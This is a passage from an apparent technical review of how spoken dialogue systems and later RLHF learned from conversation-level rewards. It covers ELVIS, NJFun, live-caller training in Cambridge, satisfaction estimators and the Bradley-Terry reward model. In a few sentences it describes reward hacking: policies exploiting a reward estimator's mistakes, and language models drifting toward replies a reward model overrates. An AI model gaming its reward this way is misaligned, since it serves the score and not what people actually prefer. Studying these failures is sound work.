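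Engelbrecht and colleagues suspected that these users still remembered the errors after forgiving them. Their model sometimes predicted ratings that were too high, possibly because users lower their ratings more readily when a conversation already has a long history of problems. In the version of the model that best fitted the two test conversations, the effect of an error depended on whether the previous turn had also gone wrong. But the researchers had chosen that version because it fitted those conversations, and it did somewhat worse on the original ones. They did not have enough data to look further back than one turn.

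In the laboratory calls to Let's Go, Ultes and colleagues predicted users' ratings no better when they used the estimate for the previous exchange. This is only weak evidence against an effect of earlier exchanges on ratings, because the predictors already included running counts, and only the models that used the previous estimate were tested on entirely new calls.

Unlike these running ratings, the overall ratings from the music player and Alexa studies show how users judged the whole conversation after it ended, and no rule limited how they could change. The music player ratings suggest that satisfaction depends on which events follow which, and the Alexa ratings suggest that bad replies may affect the overall rating slightly more than good ones. Neither study shows whether problems late in a conversation lower the rating more than early ones.

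The restaurant experiment could be adapted to test whether the timing of misunderstandings affects the rating. The hidden operator would play the same three misunderstandings near the start of the call for half of the users and near the end for the other half, and each user would rate the call once afterwards. All users would have to get the same result, since a call that breaks off after late misunderstandings would differ in task success as well as in order. None of these studies made that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gap between a 5 and a 2 in the invented calls would appear in callers' own ratings.

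## How did systems first learn from the outcome of a whole conversation?

In the 1990s, designers usually wrote dialogue policies by hand, built a few versions of a system and compared them on real calls, as Danieli and Gerbino did with their two timetable agents. Each version needs its own set of calls, so this method can test only a handful of policies. Later in the decade, researchers began to build systems that varied their behaviour from call to call, and used the results to calculate which choices led to the best conversations. The reward was a single score for the whole call, given only at the end.

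### A conversation as a Markov decision process

These researchers treated a conversation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of decisions with uncertain results. The state summarizes the conversation so far, for example that the system has both cities but not the date. The action is what the system does next, such as asking for the date. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state after an action, since nobody can know in advance what the caller will say or how accurately the recognizer will transcribe it. Each action earns a numerical reward, which can be 0 until the call ends. The best dialogue policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

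Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert introduced this formulation in 1997 and developed it in *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000). They trained a policy for air-travel enquiries on conversations with a simulated user, and it resembled one that several research groups had designed by hand. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (2000), Walker recalls suggesting in 1993 that systems could learn this way. There was no good formula for the final score then. Task completion, elapsed time and user satisfaction each seemed to miss something important, and PARADISE was partly an attempt to provide a better formula.

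### How a final score reaches an early choice

The calculation gives a value to every action in every state. This Q-value is the total reward the system can expect if it takes that action now and makes the best choices afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, which researchers estimate from how often s′ followed action a in state s in the training calls. "Max" means the value for the best action available in s′, and the sum is over all possible next states.

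Suppose a timetable system holds three-step conversations. It opens either with "How can I help you?" or with a directed request for the two cities and the time of day. It then either confirms what it heard or goes straight on. Finally it names a train, and the caller rates the call from 0 to 10. In the training calls the system makes both choices at random, with these invented results:

| Opening | Recognizer's confidence | How often | Average rating if the system confirms | Average rating if it doesn't |
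|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | High | 50% | 7 | 9 |
| Open | Low | 50% | 7 | 1 |
| Directed | High | 80% | 6 | 8 |
| Directed | Low | 20% | 6 | 2 |

All Q-values start at 0, and a program applies the formula to every state and action again and again. After the first pass, only the last step has a value, which is the average rating of the calls that reached it by that route. The second pass carries these ratings back to the choice about confirming. After an open question and a low-confidence answer, for example, confirming is now worth 7 and going straight on is worth 1. The third pass reaches the opening:

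Open question: 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.0

Directed question: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6

Further passes change nothing. The learned policy starts with the open question and confirms only when confidence is low. Simply averaging the ratings of the training calls would have favored the directed question, 6.4 to 6.0, because many calls with an open question went wrong when the system didn't confirm. The formula is instead based on the assumption that the system will confirm when it should.

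This procedure is called value iteration. The ELVIS calculation was also value iteration, although Walker calls the method Q-learning, a term that usually means updating the Q-values after each step without estimating any probabilities.

Higashinaka and colleagues had little success inferring which utterances led to a conversation's overall rating, partly because harmless acts such as apologies can be most common in bad conversations. The task is easier here because the system chooses its actions at random. If it apologizes after a random half of its errors, the calls with and without an apology will otherwise be alike on average, so any difference in scores that persists over many calls is due to the apology.

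The calculation is exact only if the state includes everything in the call so far that affects what happens next. *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Singh, Kearns and colleagues, 1999) explains that the only state sure to do this is the whole conversation up to that point. But hardly any two calls are identical, so most of these states would occur only once, too rarely to count what usually follows them. Researchers therefore reduce the conversation to a few features and hope that not too much is lost.

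Singh and colleagues tried this on 146 recorded calls to TOOT, the train-timetable system. The state recorded which of five details the system had obtained and whether the caller had confirmed them all. The reward was 1 if the caller said they would use TOOT again, 0 for "maybe" and −1 for "no". From this reward alone, the program learned a sensible policy of asking for missing details, confirming all five together and then telling the caller about the train. The paper reports no test of the policy on new callers.

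### ELVIS: learning from predicted satisfaction

Walker did run such a test, with the telephone email system ELVIS. The system had three decisions to learn:

| Decision | Options | Learned choice |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads the conversation | The system tells callers what they can say at each step, or callers take the lead | The system |
| What to do when several messages match a request | List them and read the first, only list them, or list them and tell the caller how to pick one | List them and read the first |
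| How to summarize a mailbox | By sender and subject, by whichever of the two suits the context, or by asking the caller which to use | Sender and subject at first, later whichever suits the context |

For training, 73 people made three calls each, 219 in all, to a version of ELVIS that chose among these options at random. Each call involved two tasks. Walker used PARADISE to derive the reward from callers' answers to a satisfaction survey:

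Performance = 0.27 × completion + 0.54 × recognition − 0.09 × interruptions + 0.15 × rejections

Completion here means that callers believed they had finished the task. The formula explained 39% of the variance in satisfaction. Unlike most PARADISE formulas, it was also tested on calls that were not used to set its weights, and it explained 38% of the variance there. Oddly, the score rises with rejections, the share of utterances that ELVIS said it had not understood. The recognition measure already takes rejections into account, so the two partly offset each other, but no designer would want a system to maximize rejections.

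ELVIS needed 13 variables to run a call, with 110,592 possible combinations of values. Walker kept only four of them for learning: whether the system knew the caller's name, who was leading the conversation, how many tasks the caller had completed, and whether the caller wanted to read or summarize messages. That left 18 states and about a million possible policies.

An earlier paper, *Learning Optimal Dialogue Strategies* (Walker, Fromer and Narayanan, 1998), also favored letting the system lead. After 108 calls, it estimated the value of letting the system lead at 0.25 and of letting callers lead at −0.17, on a scale where a value of 1 means predicted satisfaction one standard deviation above average.

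#### How firm is a test on 18 calls?

Six new people then made three calls each to a version of ELVIS with a fixed policy. This policy matched the learned one except that, throughout the call, ELVIS summarized by whichever attribute suited the context. Walker made this change because a system outside an experiment can't tell how many of their tasks callers have completed. Walker acknowledged that the fixed policy might not be the best one.

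Average satisfaction rose from 27.5 in training to 31.7 in testing, on a scale that runs up to 40, even though the test calls took about a minute longer. The difference was just significant (p = 0.047). This is the p-value one would get by comparing one average per person, which is the right approach when people make several calls each, but it means the result depends on six people. If one of them had rated every call ten points lower, the average would have been 30.0 and the difference would probably not have been significant.

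The comparison also exaggerates the learned policy's advantage, because the training average includes calls with every option, good and bad. In the training calls where the system led, satisfaction already averaged 28.9, compared with 25.0 where callers led. A simple comparison of those two versions would have found this difference. Only the remaining 2.8 points could come from the choices about reading and summarizing, and with six test users that gain could easily be due to chance. Walker accepted that an experiment of this size could have used traditional methods, and described its main purpose as showing that learning was feasible.

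The result depended heavily on the choice of reward. Callers could complete the tasks with any version of ELVIS, so Walker expected that rewarding completion alone would have shown no difference between the options. A reward that counted turns might have reversed the first decision, as with the two Italian agents. Training calls had about 46 turns when the system led and 38 when callers led, and callers reported completing the task in 87% and 80% of these calls, respectively. If each turn subtracted one point, letting the system lead would score higher only if completion added more than about 107 points.

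### NJFun: learning from task completion

The AT&T researchers designed their next system, NJFun, to have far more to learn. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) describes the system, which told callers about things to do in New Jersey, such as museums, cruises and wineries. NJFun needed an activity, a location and a time of day to search its database, and it asked for each at most twice.

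The designers fixed the obvious decisions and left two kinds open. The first was how much freedom to give the caller when asking for an activity or location. NJFun could start with "How may I help you?" or tell the caller to name an activity. When it had to ask again, it could ask for only that detail or mention that the caller could add others. The second was whether to confirm a detail or move on. With two options in each of 42 states, there were 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies.

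The state for learning had seven features. They recorded whether NJFun had greeted the caller, which detail it was working on, whether it had a value for it, how confident the recognizer was or whether the caller had confirmed the value, how often it had asked, whether the recognizer had been listening only for that detail, and whether there had been trouble with an earlier detail. Only 62 combinations could occur. One call, from someone who wanted a morning's wine tasting near Lambertville, went like this:

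| State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the call | Ask "How may I help you?" | 0 |
| Has an activity, high confidence | Move on without confirming | 0 |
| Has a location, high confidence, no earlier trouble | Ask whether the location is right | 0 |
| Has a time, high confidence, no earlier trouble | Ask whether the time is right | 0 |
| Has finished collecting details | Name a winery | 1 |

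The state shows that NJFun has a location but not which one, so calls about Lambertville also help it learn how to handle calls about Morristown.

For training, 54 AT&T employees attempted six set tasks and completed 311 calls, in which NJFun chose at random between its two options. The reward for a call was 1 if the database search used exactly the activity, location and time in the task, and −1 otherwise. The learned policy began with the open question. If it had to ask again, it accepted only an activity from a list, but it usually still let callers add a time when they gave the location. It confirmed details mainly when the recognizer's confidence was low, though the threshold varied with the detail and with how the call had gone.

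#### Completion rose, but ratings did not

Another 21 employees then made 124 calls with the learned policy.

| Measure | Training | Test | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls with all three details right | 52% | 64% | 0.059 |
| Number of details right, or −1 if any was wrong | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.029 |
| Details recognized, with half a point for a missing one (0 to 3) | 2.48 | 2.67 | 0.038 |
| Caller's verdict: bad, so-so or good (−1 to 1) | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
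| Easy to find a place (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.39 | 0.98 |
| Knew what to say (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.64 | 0.71 |
| NJFun understood me (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.52 | 0.58 |
| Would use it regularly (1 to 5) | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

The measure that NJFun was trained on rose by 12 percentage points, narrowly missing the usual threshold for significance. Two related measures, which also give credit for partly correct searches, improved significantly. None of the callers' own ratings changed significantly. *Automatic Optimization of Dialogue Management* (2000), by Litman, Kearns and colleagues, reports total survey scores of 13.38 out of 20 for training and 13.29 for the test. Test callers gave fewer very good and very bad ratings, which the researchers could not explain.

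Callers may still have cared about success. In the Communicator evaluation of 2000, task completion had a weight of 0.43. If it mattered as much here, a 12-point rise in completion would raise satisfaction by a tenth of a standard deviation, far too little to detect with 21 people. The ratings show that any gain in satisfaction was small.

The improvement was also uneven. Completion fell from 66% to 55% on the first two tasks, which could be chance, and rose from 46% to 69% on the last four. Singh and colleagues suggested that the policy suited people who had learned to use the system, since most training calls came from callers who had already completed two tasks. But everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the effect of practice can't be separated from the effect of the task. In training, callers did worse on the later tasks despite the practice, which suggests that those tasks were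 harder and that the learned policy may instead be better at hard requests.

#### Was it better than a policy written by hand?

Random choices are a weak baseline, so *Empirical Evaluation of a Reinforcement Learning Spoken Dialogue System* (Singh, Kearns and colleagues, 2000) compares the learned policy with five simple ones. This required no new calls. Some training calls happened to follow a given policy from beginning to end, and these show how well it would have done. Of the 12 calls that matched the learned policy, 10 succeeded. The best simple policy, which always used open questions and always confirmed, succeeded in 7 of 11. The other four succeeded in 20% to 46% of their matching calls.

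These figures are biased towards the learned policy, because the program had chosen it using the same calls. For each state, it picked the option that had done better in training, and some options had done better by luck. The learned policy succeeded in 83% of the training calls that matched it, and the Markov model predicted 77%. In the test calls, which had new callers and so avoided this bias, it succeeded in 64%, the same rate as in the simple policy's 11 calls. NJFun's policy was probably better than choosing at random, but there is little evidence that it was better than the most similar rule a designer could have written in a sentence.

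Singh and colleagues also checked their model on 1,000 random policies. Its predictions correlated at 0.31 with the results of the training calls that matched each policy, and at 0.50 for policies with more than ten such calls. This shows that the model reflected a real pattern in the calls, though some of the agreement is automatic because the predictions came from the same calls.

### The price of learning from real callers

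NJFun could search trillions of policies with 311 calls because it learned about each state separately. A call that passes through five states provides evidence about the choices in all five, whereas the traditional method counts it only towards the one policy it followed. But callers reached eight of the states fewer than ten times each, which leaves about five tries per option at most. A success rate based on five calls is typically off by about 22 percentage points, so the learned choices in those states were not much better than random ones.

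The states had to be this crude because there were so few calls. Adding one yes-or-no feature can double the number of states and so halve the number of tries in each. NJFun therefore kept only one feature for trouble with earlier details, and ignored how well it had understood the caller on average. It could distinguish a call that had gone badly from one that had gone well, but not a call with one early error from a call with five. The ELVIS states left out recognition problems altogether, so ELVIS could not learn to take the lead after repeated misunderstandings. Its designers had in any case fixed who led for the whole call to avoid confusing people. Designers had to decide which features to keep before they had any results, and Singh and colleagues had no general method for choosing them.

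NJFun could also learn only to choose among options that its designers had prepared. If none of their prompts had worked well, it would have learned which was least bad. It could learn when to confirm a location, but not whether it might be better to confirm all three details together, an option that TOOT had. The designers wrote every prompt, and because real callers would hear them in random combinations, they had to make sure that every possible sequence made sense.

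More calls would have allowed richer states and more options, but collecting them from people was too slow and expensive. *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) notes that systems could in theory learn from human users or recorded calls, but the space of possible dialogues is typically vast. Researchers increasingly turned to user simulators, which Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert had used from the start.

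## Which reward worked with real users: task success, user ratings or estimated satisfaction?

The most common reward for training dialogue policies was a bonus for task success, often 20 points, minus one point for each turn, which many papers count as a whole exchange. This reward depends on whether each call succeeded, which is usually unknown with real callers, so researchers also tried callers' own ratings and reward estimators, models that predict success or satisfaction from the conversation. In tests with people, all these rewards produced policies with broadly similar success rates. But the people were nearly always paid to carry out set tasks, so the results may not hold for callers with their own goals.

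### How many turns is a success worth?

Suppose a system can confirm details explicitly, which takes 7 turns and succeeds in 90% of calls, or implicitly, which takes 4 turns and succeeds in 70%. The average reward is the success rate times the bonus for success, minus the number of turns.

| Bonus for success | Explicit confirmation | Implicit confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 − 7 = 2 | 7 − 4 = 3 |
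| 15 | 13.5 − 7 = 6.5 | 10.5 − 4 = 6.5 |
| 20 | 18 − 7 = 11 | 14 − 4 = 10 |

With a bonus of 20, a system would learn to confirm explicitly, and with a bonus of 10, implicitly. At 15 the two strategies tie, because the higher success rate of explicit confirmation is then worth exactly the three extra turns it takes.

Rieser and Lemon (2011), in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, object that designers usually choose such figures without evidence. They used PARADISE to derive the figures from users' ratings instead. Twenty-one people in a driving simulator asked for music from what they believed was a computer. Hidden operators answered and could show lists of songs on a screen. After each of four tasks, the users rated how easy it had been. In the resulting formula, each turn subtracts 20.2 points and a fully completed task adds 118, so completing a task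 offsets only about six turns. With those weights, implicit confirmation would be the better choice in the example above.

The formula explained 14% of the variance in the ratings, so its weights are very uncertain. They also depend on how often users fail. When Rieser and Lemon fitted the formula again to conversations with their finished system, task completion dropped out because users had completed almost every task, so the result doesn't show whether they cared about success.

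A third term in the reward favoured lists of a suitable length, about 15 songs on the screen or at most three read aloud. Rieser and Lemon trained a policy on about 20,000 simulated conversations and tested it on 17 people, who typed their requests. These users found their tasks easier with the learned policy than with one that imitated the average hidden operator (5.5 compared with 4.8 on a seven-point scale). But the imitating policy was a rather poor one to compare against, because it put an average of 52 songs on the screen, while the learned policy put 9. Rieser and Lemon also didn't train a policy on a success bonus, so the test doesn't show whether a reward derived from ratings is better than one.

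### Training on simulated users

The 20,000 conversations needed no human users because a program called a user simulator played the user. A common design, the agenda-based simulator, first picks a random goal, such as finding a cheap Chinese restaurant and its phone number. It then makes an agenda of things to say and updates both as the conversation goes on. An error model garbles some of the simulated user's input to imitate a speech recognizer. The simulator and the system usually exchange dialogue acts rather than speech, so thousands of calls can run quickly. Because the simulator chose the goal, a program can check exactly whether the system met it.

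Real callers behave differently from simulated ones, especially when a call goes badly. Su, Gašić and Young (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation*, compared simulated calls with those of paid callers to a restaurant information service in Cambridge. Successful calls followed similar patterns in both groups. In failed calls, most simulated users continued to the limit of 30 exchanges, whereas people stopped when they lost patience. A policy trained only on the simulator may therefore learn little about how to keep an annoyed caller on the line.

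### Learning from live callers

By 2011, researchers at the University of Cambridge could train a policy on people directly. Because their system could mishear the caller, it kept a probability for each thing the caller might want. Earlier learning methods needed around 100,000 conversations to train such a system. In *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*, Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that here assumes similar situations have similar values. One call therefore provides evidence about many situations, including some that no caller has reached yet, whereas NJFun had to learn about each state separately.

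The method also estimates how uncertain each value is. The system mostly tries actions that might be good and rarely repeats those it has found to be bad, which spares callers some of the worst experiences.

Over 24 days, 252 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk made 2,960 calls to find pubs and restaurants in Cambridge. After each call, they pressed 1 if they believed they had completed their task and 0 if not, and the system updated its policy. At first the system chose at random, and in one early call it gave a pub's phone number when someone asked whether the pub allowed children. After 680 calls, the success rate that callers reported was statistically indistinguishable from that of a policy trained on a simulator.

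The success rate that callers reported rose and fell as training continued. After about 1,500 calls, it diverged from the rate measured by an objective check, which counted a call as successful only if the system had provided everything in the assigned task. The next table compares callers' reports with this check for three policies.

| | Random policy | Policy learning from callers | Policy trained on a simulator |
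|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 114 | 2,960 | 466 |
| Callers reported success | 36.3% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
| System provided everything in the task | 17.7% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| Reported success when the task was complete | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Reported success when it was incomplete | 26% | 57% | 68% |

Gašić and colleagues suggest that callers easily recognize a failure when the system behaves irrationally, but find it harder once the system behaves sensibly. Many of the callers who reported success after an incomplete task may also have had good reason to. In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) give the example of someone who is told to get a restaurant's phone number and address but asks only for the number. The system answers every question and the caller reports success, yet the call fails the check. This happens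 because the researchers set the task, and someone who actually needed the address would be much less likely to forget it.

Wrong rewards are harmful whichever side is right. In simulations by Gašić and colleagues, giving the system an incorrect reward 30% of the time did much more damage than misunderstanding rates of up to 50%. They also retrained one policy on 1,952 of the recorded calls and another on only the 1,362 of these in which the caller's report and the check agreed. The second policy did better in simulation, although it learned from 30% fewer calls.

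Two years later, Gašić, Breslin and colleagues applied this filter during live training in *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction*. They ignored every call in which the caller's judgement didn't match the check, which left 1,081 of 1,274 calls. This time the system improved smoothly. They then compared a policy trained on 1,000 live calls with two trained on a simulator.

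| Training | Test calls with people | Success rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated calls | 400 | 93.5% | 12.5 |
| 100,000 simulated calls | 397 | 91.2% | 11.6 |
| 1,000 live calls | 410 | 96.8% | 13.4 |

The policy trained on people was significantly better than the other two, after training on far fewer calls. Ten times as much training in simulation brought no improvement, and Gašić and colleagues suspect that the policy had begun to fit peculiarities of the simulator.

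A public service can't use this filter, because it doesn't know what its callers want. Their reports alone would be incomplete, because many people hang up as soon as they have their information. Su and colleagues add that some callers may be too polite to report a failure, and that paid callers may worry that a bad report will affect their payment.

### Predicting success without knowing the task

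In *Learning from Real Users*, Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015) trained a neural network to judge success from the conversation alone. For each exchange, the network receives the user's most likely dialogue act, the probabilities of what the user wants, the system's action and the number of exchanges so far. At the end of the call, it estimates the probability that the call succeeded. The policy gets its 20 points if that probability is above 50%.

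The network learned from simulated calls, which a program could label as successes or failures. Simulated users never forget part of their task, so success in these calls means that the system provided everything the user asked for. The network can apply the same test to a real call without a record of the caller's task. After training on 18,000 simulated calls, it labelled more than 93% of new simulated calls correctly.

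Su and colleagues then had paid callers train three policies with the network's judgements as the reward and three with the filter, which kept only calls where the caller and the check agreed. Each policy learned from 500 calls, but the filter needed about 850 calls to yield that many. In 600 further calls, callers reported success 89.5% of the time with the network-trained policies and 84.9% with the filter-trained ones. With 300 calls per group, a gap of this size could be due to chance. Still, the network seems to have been at least as useful as a check that required knowing the task, and it did this without discarding any calls.

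A developer needs a simulator or a large set of labelled calls to train the network. If real callers differ too much from the simulated ones, the network may reward the wrong conversations, and the developer may not notice without asking callers.

### Asking only when the model is unsure

The 2016 method of Su and colleagues avoids the simulator by training the reward estimator and the policy together on live calls. It has three steps:

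1. A network compresses each finished call into 64 numbers. It learned to do this by reconstructing recorded calls from their compressed form, which required 8,565 recordings but no ratings.
2. A Gaussian process predicts whether the call succeeded from the ratings of similar calls. It allows for careless answers, so a single odd rating among many similar calls has little influence.
3. If the predicted probability of success is between 15% and 85%, the system asks the caller, "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" The answer becomes the reward and a new training example. Otherwise the prediction itself decides the reward.

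At the start, when the estimator has no examples, the system asks after nearly every call.

Su and colleagues compared this method with three other rewards, training three policies on each. The table shows the share of calls that callers reported as successful in each of two training stages. The second stage used only two of the rewards.

| How the system decided whether a call succeeded | Calls 400 to 500 | Calls 500 to 850 |
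|---|---|---|
| Caller and objective check had to agree | 85.0% | |
| Network trained on simulated calls | 89.0% | |
| Caller's rating after every call | 90.7% | 87.1% |
| Estimator that asked when unsure | 91.7% | 90.9% |

In the first stage, the last three rewards did about equally well. The filter did somewhat worse, even though it used the most information. In the second stage, the estimator had a statistically significant lead over callers' ratings. Su and colleagues attribute this lead to the estimator's tolerance of inconsistent answers. But their margin of error treats the 1,050 calls for each reward as independent, and these calls came from only three training runs, so three new runs might well produce a different gap.

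The reduction in rating requests is much clearer. The estimator requested 454 ratings in 2,550 calls, about 150 per policy, while the other policies that used ratings needed one after every call. Reward models in RLHF likewise replace most human judgements with predictions.

In the remaining 2,096 calls, the estimator relied on its own prediction, which matched the caller's rating about 95% of the time. Always predicting success would have been right nearly as often, because callers rated 90% of these calls as successful. The estimator predicted success for about half of the 204 calls that callers rated as failures, and rewarded the policy for them. This seems to have done little harm, perhaps because the system had asked about the most doubtful calls. It would matter more if the estimator were used to find a service's remaining failures.

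### Interaction Quality as the reward

A call can succeed and still be unpleasant. Su and colleagues acknowledge that a reward based mainly on success may be too simple for many commercial services. Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, in *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning*, replaced success with an estimate of Interaction Quality, the score from 1 to 5 that expert raters give after each exchange. Their reward uses only the estimate at the end of the call:

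Reward = 5 × (final Interaction Quality − 1) − number of exchanges

A final Interaction Quality score of 5 adds 20 points, as much as task success does under the usual reward, and a final score of 1 adds none. In the two invented bus calls with three failures each, both callers got the right time after ten exchanges, so the usual reward would be 10 for both. With Interaction Quality, the call with early trouble ends on a 5 and still gets 10, but the call with late trouble ends on a 2 and gets −5.

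The estimator was a support vector machine trained on 200 rated calls to Let's Go, the Pittsburgh bus information service. None of its 16 input measures concerns buses, so Ultes and colleagues could use it for other services without collecting new ratings.

A published restaurant call shows how the rewards can differ. The caller asks for expensive European food. The system repeats its greeting, asks about the price range three times, and finally recommends a café. The usual reward for this successful call of seven exchanges is 13 points. Estimated satisfaction was 1, which gives a reward of −7. Ultes and colleagues found that policies trained on Interaction Quality repeated themselves less.

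#### Results in simulation

Ultes and colleagues trained policies for six services, including restaurants, hotels and laptops, on 1,000 simulated calls each. In a later study, Ultes introduced an estimator that reads the exchanges in both directions (a BiLSTM network) and tested it on five services. The figures below are averages across services, with the success-based reward first in each pair and Interaction Quality second.

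| Estimator | Understanding errors | Success rate | Estimated Interaction Quality | Exchanges per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0% | 93%, 93% | 3.1, 3.4 | 5.8, 5.6 |
| Support vector machine | 15% | 73%, 71% | 2.7, 3.3 | 7.2, 6.2 |
| Support vector machine | 30% | 60%, 55% | 2.5, 2.9 | 8.2, 7.5 |
| BiLSTM | 0% | 98%, 98% | 3.3, 3.5 | 5.8, 5.5 |
| BiLSTM | 15% | 92%, 91% | 3.0, 3.2 | 7.1, 6.5 |
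| BiLSTM | 30% | 83%, 82% | 2.8, 3.0 | 8.2, 7.7 |

When there were no understanding errors, the two rewards led to the same success rates. With errors, Interaction Quality led to slightly lower success rates on average and much lower ones for some services. For Cambridge hotels in the first study, success fell from 79% to 66% at an error rate of 15%. Ultes and colleagues suggest that when there are many recognition errors, a successful call is hardly more satisfying than a failed one, so the policy earns little extra reward for succeeding. They propose combining success and satisfaction in one reward.

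The gains in Interaction Quality are weak evidence that the conversations were better. The same estimator provided the reward and measured the result, so a policy that had learned to exploit the estimator's mistakes would also get a high score. Simulated users have no satisfaction to check the estimates against. A better test would be to score each policy with the estimator it wasn't trained on, but the BiLSTM study doesn't report this.

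The first estimator was also less accurate than it had seemed. Its average recall was 0.55 when exchanges from the same call could appear in both the training and the test data. When Ultes kept each call entirely in one set or the other, recall fell to 0.44, compared with 0.54 for the BiLSTM. Task success fell less in the study with the more accurate estimator, but the two studies also had very different baseline success rates, so the estimator may not explain the smaller loss.

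An earlier simulated test by Ultes, Miehle and Minker (2017), in *On the Applicability of a User Satisfaction-based Reward for Dialogue Policy Learning*, had also found that Interaction Quality could match or improve on a success-based reward. Results from an estimator that uses the words of the conversation vary much more. Rojas-Barahona (2021), in *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, trained one on rated Let's Go calls and used it in simulations without understanding errors:

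| Service | Success with the success-based reward | Success with Interaction Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Bus times, four search details | 99% | 99% |
| Bus times, six search details | 81% | 97% |
| Cambridge restaurants | 99% | 44% |

A satisfaction reward can lead to more task success than a reward for success itself. One possible reason is that most early calls on a hard task fail, so a success bonus gives the policy little to learn from, while a five-level satisfaction score can still distinguish a bad failure from a near miss. The estimator did badly on restaurants because it had learned from the wording of conversations about buses. Success there also varied widely between the three training runs, so a developer could not rely on this estimator for a new service even if one run went well.

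#### Results with people

Ultes and colleagues tested their reward with people only on the Cambridge restaurant service. Paid callers trained two policies for each of three rewards: success reported by the caller and confirmed by the objective check, estimated Interaction Quality, and the caller's own satisfaction on a six-point scale. All three led to similar success rates. Callers were slightly more satisfied with the policies trained on Interaction Quality or satisfaction ratings than with those trained on success.

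These gains in satisfaction may be due to chance, since *User Satisfaction Reward Estimation Across Domains* (Ultes and Maier, 2021) presents them only as learning curves from two training runs per reward, without a significance test. The paper also tests the three rewards with real users on only one service, a simple restaurant search, where the choice of reward seems to have mattered little. A developer could use task success in the laboratory, where it can be checked, user ratings if callers are willing to give them, or estimated satisfaction if they aren't.

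### When there is no task

A success bonus makes little sense for a chatbot that talks about films or pets. In the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for university teams, users chatted without a set task, and the main signal was an optional rating from 1 to 5 afterwards. The usual penalty for each turn would also be a mistake, since people may chat longer because they are enjoying it.

These ratings are so noisy that developers need many of them. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.4 points and a new way of choosing replies raises the average by 0.1. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, developers would need about 3,000 rated conversations with each version. If 43% of users give a rating, as they did for Sounding Board, that means about 7,000 conversations per version. A chatbot as popular as Sounding Board could collect that many in a few days.

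Training a policy on these ratings is harder than comparing two versions, because the system has to learn which of its many choices affected the rating. Differences in how generously users rate can also look like differences in the quality of the replies. If agreeable people give higher ratings and are more likely to accept the offer of a story, a system that credits every reply with the rating of the whole conversation would tell too many stories. Developers can avoid this by offering a story to a random half of users and comparing the ratings of everyone who received the offer, including those who declined, with the ratings of everyone who didn't.

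## What did RLHF keep from dialogue research, and what did it drop?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), like the later dialogue systems, uses a reward learned from human judgements. But standard RLHF scores one reply at a time, so the reward doesn't measure how the conversation turned out. RLHF came mainly from research on video games, simulated robots and summaries, so it never had some features of the older rewards.

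### From a choice to a reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained programs to play Atari video games and control simulated robots. People watched two clips of a program's behaviour, one to two seconds long, and chose the one they preferred. A reward model learned to predict these choices, while the program learned to earn a high predicted reward. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 choices, which took less than an hour to make. A reward for backflips would be hard to write by hand.

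Researchers at OpenAI then applied the method to text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it to summarize Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to make the language model GPT-3 better at following customers' instructions. Their procedure has three steps. A prompt is the text the model responds to, which can include earlier turns of a conversation.

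1. Contractors write good replies to prompts, and GPT-3 learns to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors rank between four and nine of the model's replies to the same prompt. From rankings for about 33,000 prompts, a reward model learns to give a higher score to the replies that people prefer.
3. The language model writes replies to about 31,000 prompts. The reward model scores each reply, and the language model changes so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

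A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs, and the reward model learns from all of them. To turn its scores into a prediction, it uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, then:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose someone writes, "Find me somewhere to eat tonight." Reply A names a restaurant, and reply B asks what kind of food the person likes. If the model scores them 1.4 and 1.0, it predicts a 60% chance that a rater prefers A. Training tries to minimize the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.51 if the rater chose A and 0.91 if the rater chose B. If 60% of raters choose A, the average loss is lowest when A's score is about 0.4 higher than B's.

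The third step has a weakness, because the language model may find replies that the reward model overrates. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of the first step:

Reward = r(reply) − β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the original model)

β sets the strength of the penalty. If the new model is 20 times as likely as the original to write a certain reply and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.3. Stiennon and colleagues followed an earlier chatbot study here, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* by Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019). The penalty keeps replies varied and similar to those the reward model learned from. When Stiennon and colleagues trained with too weak a penalty, people liked the summaries less and less, until the reward model's scores were negatively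 correlated with human preferences.

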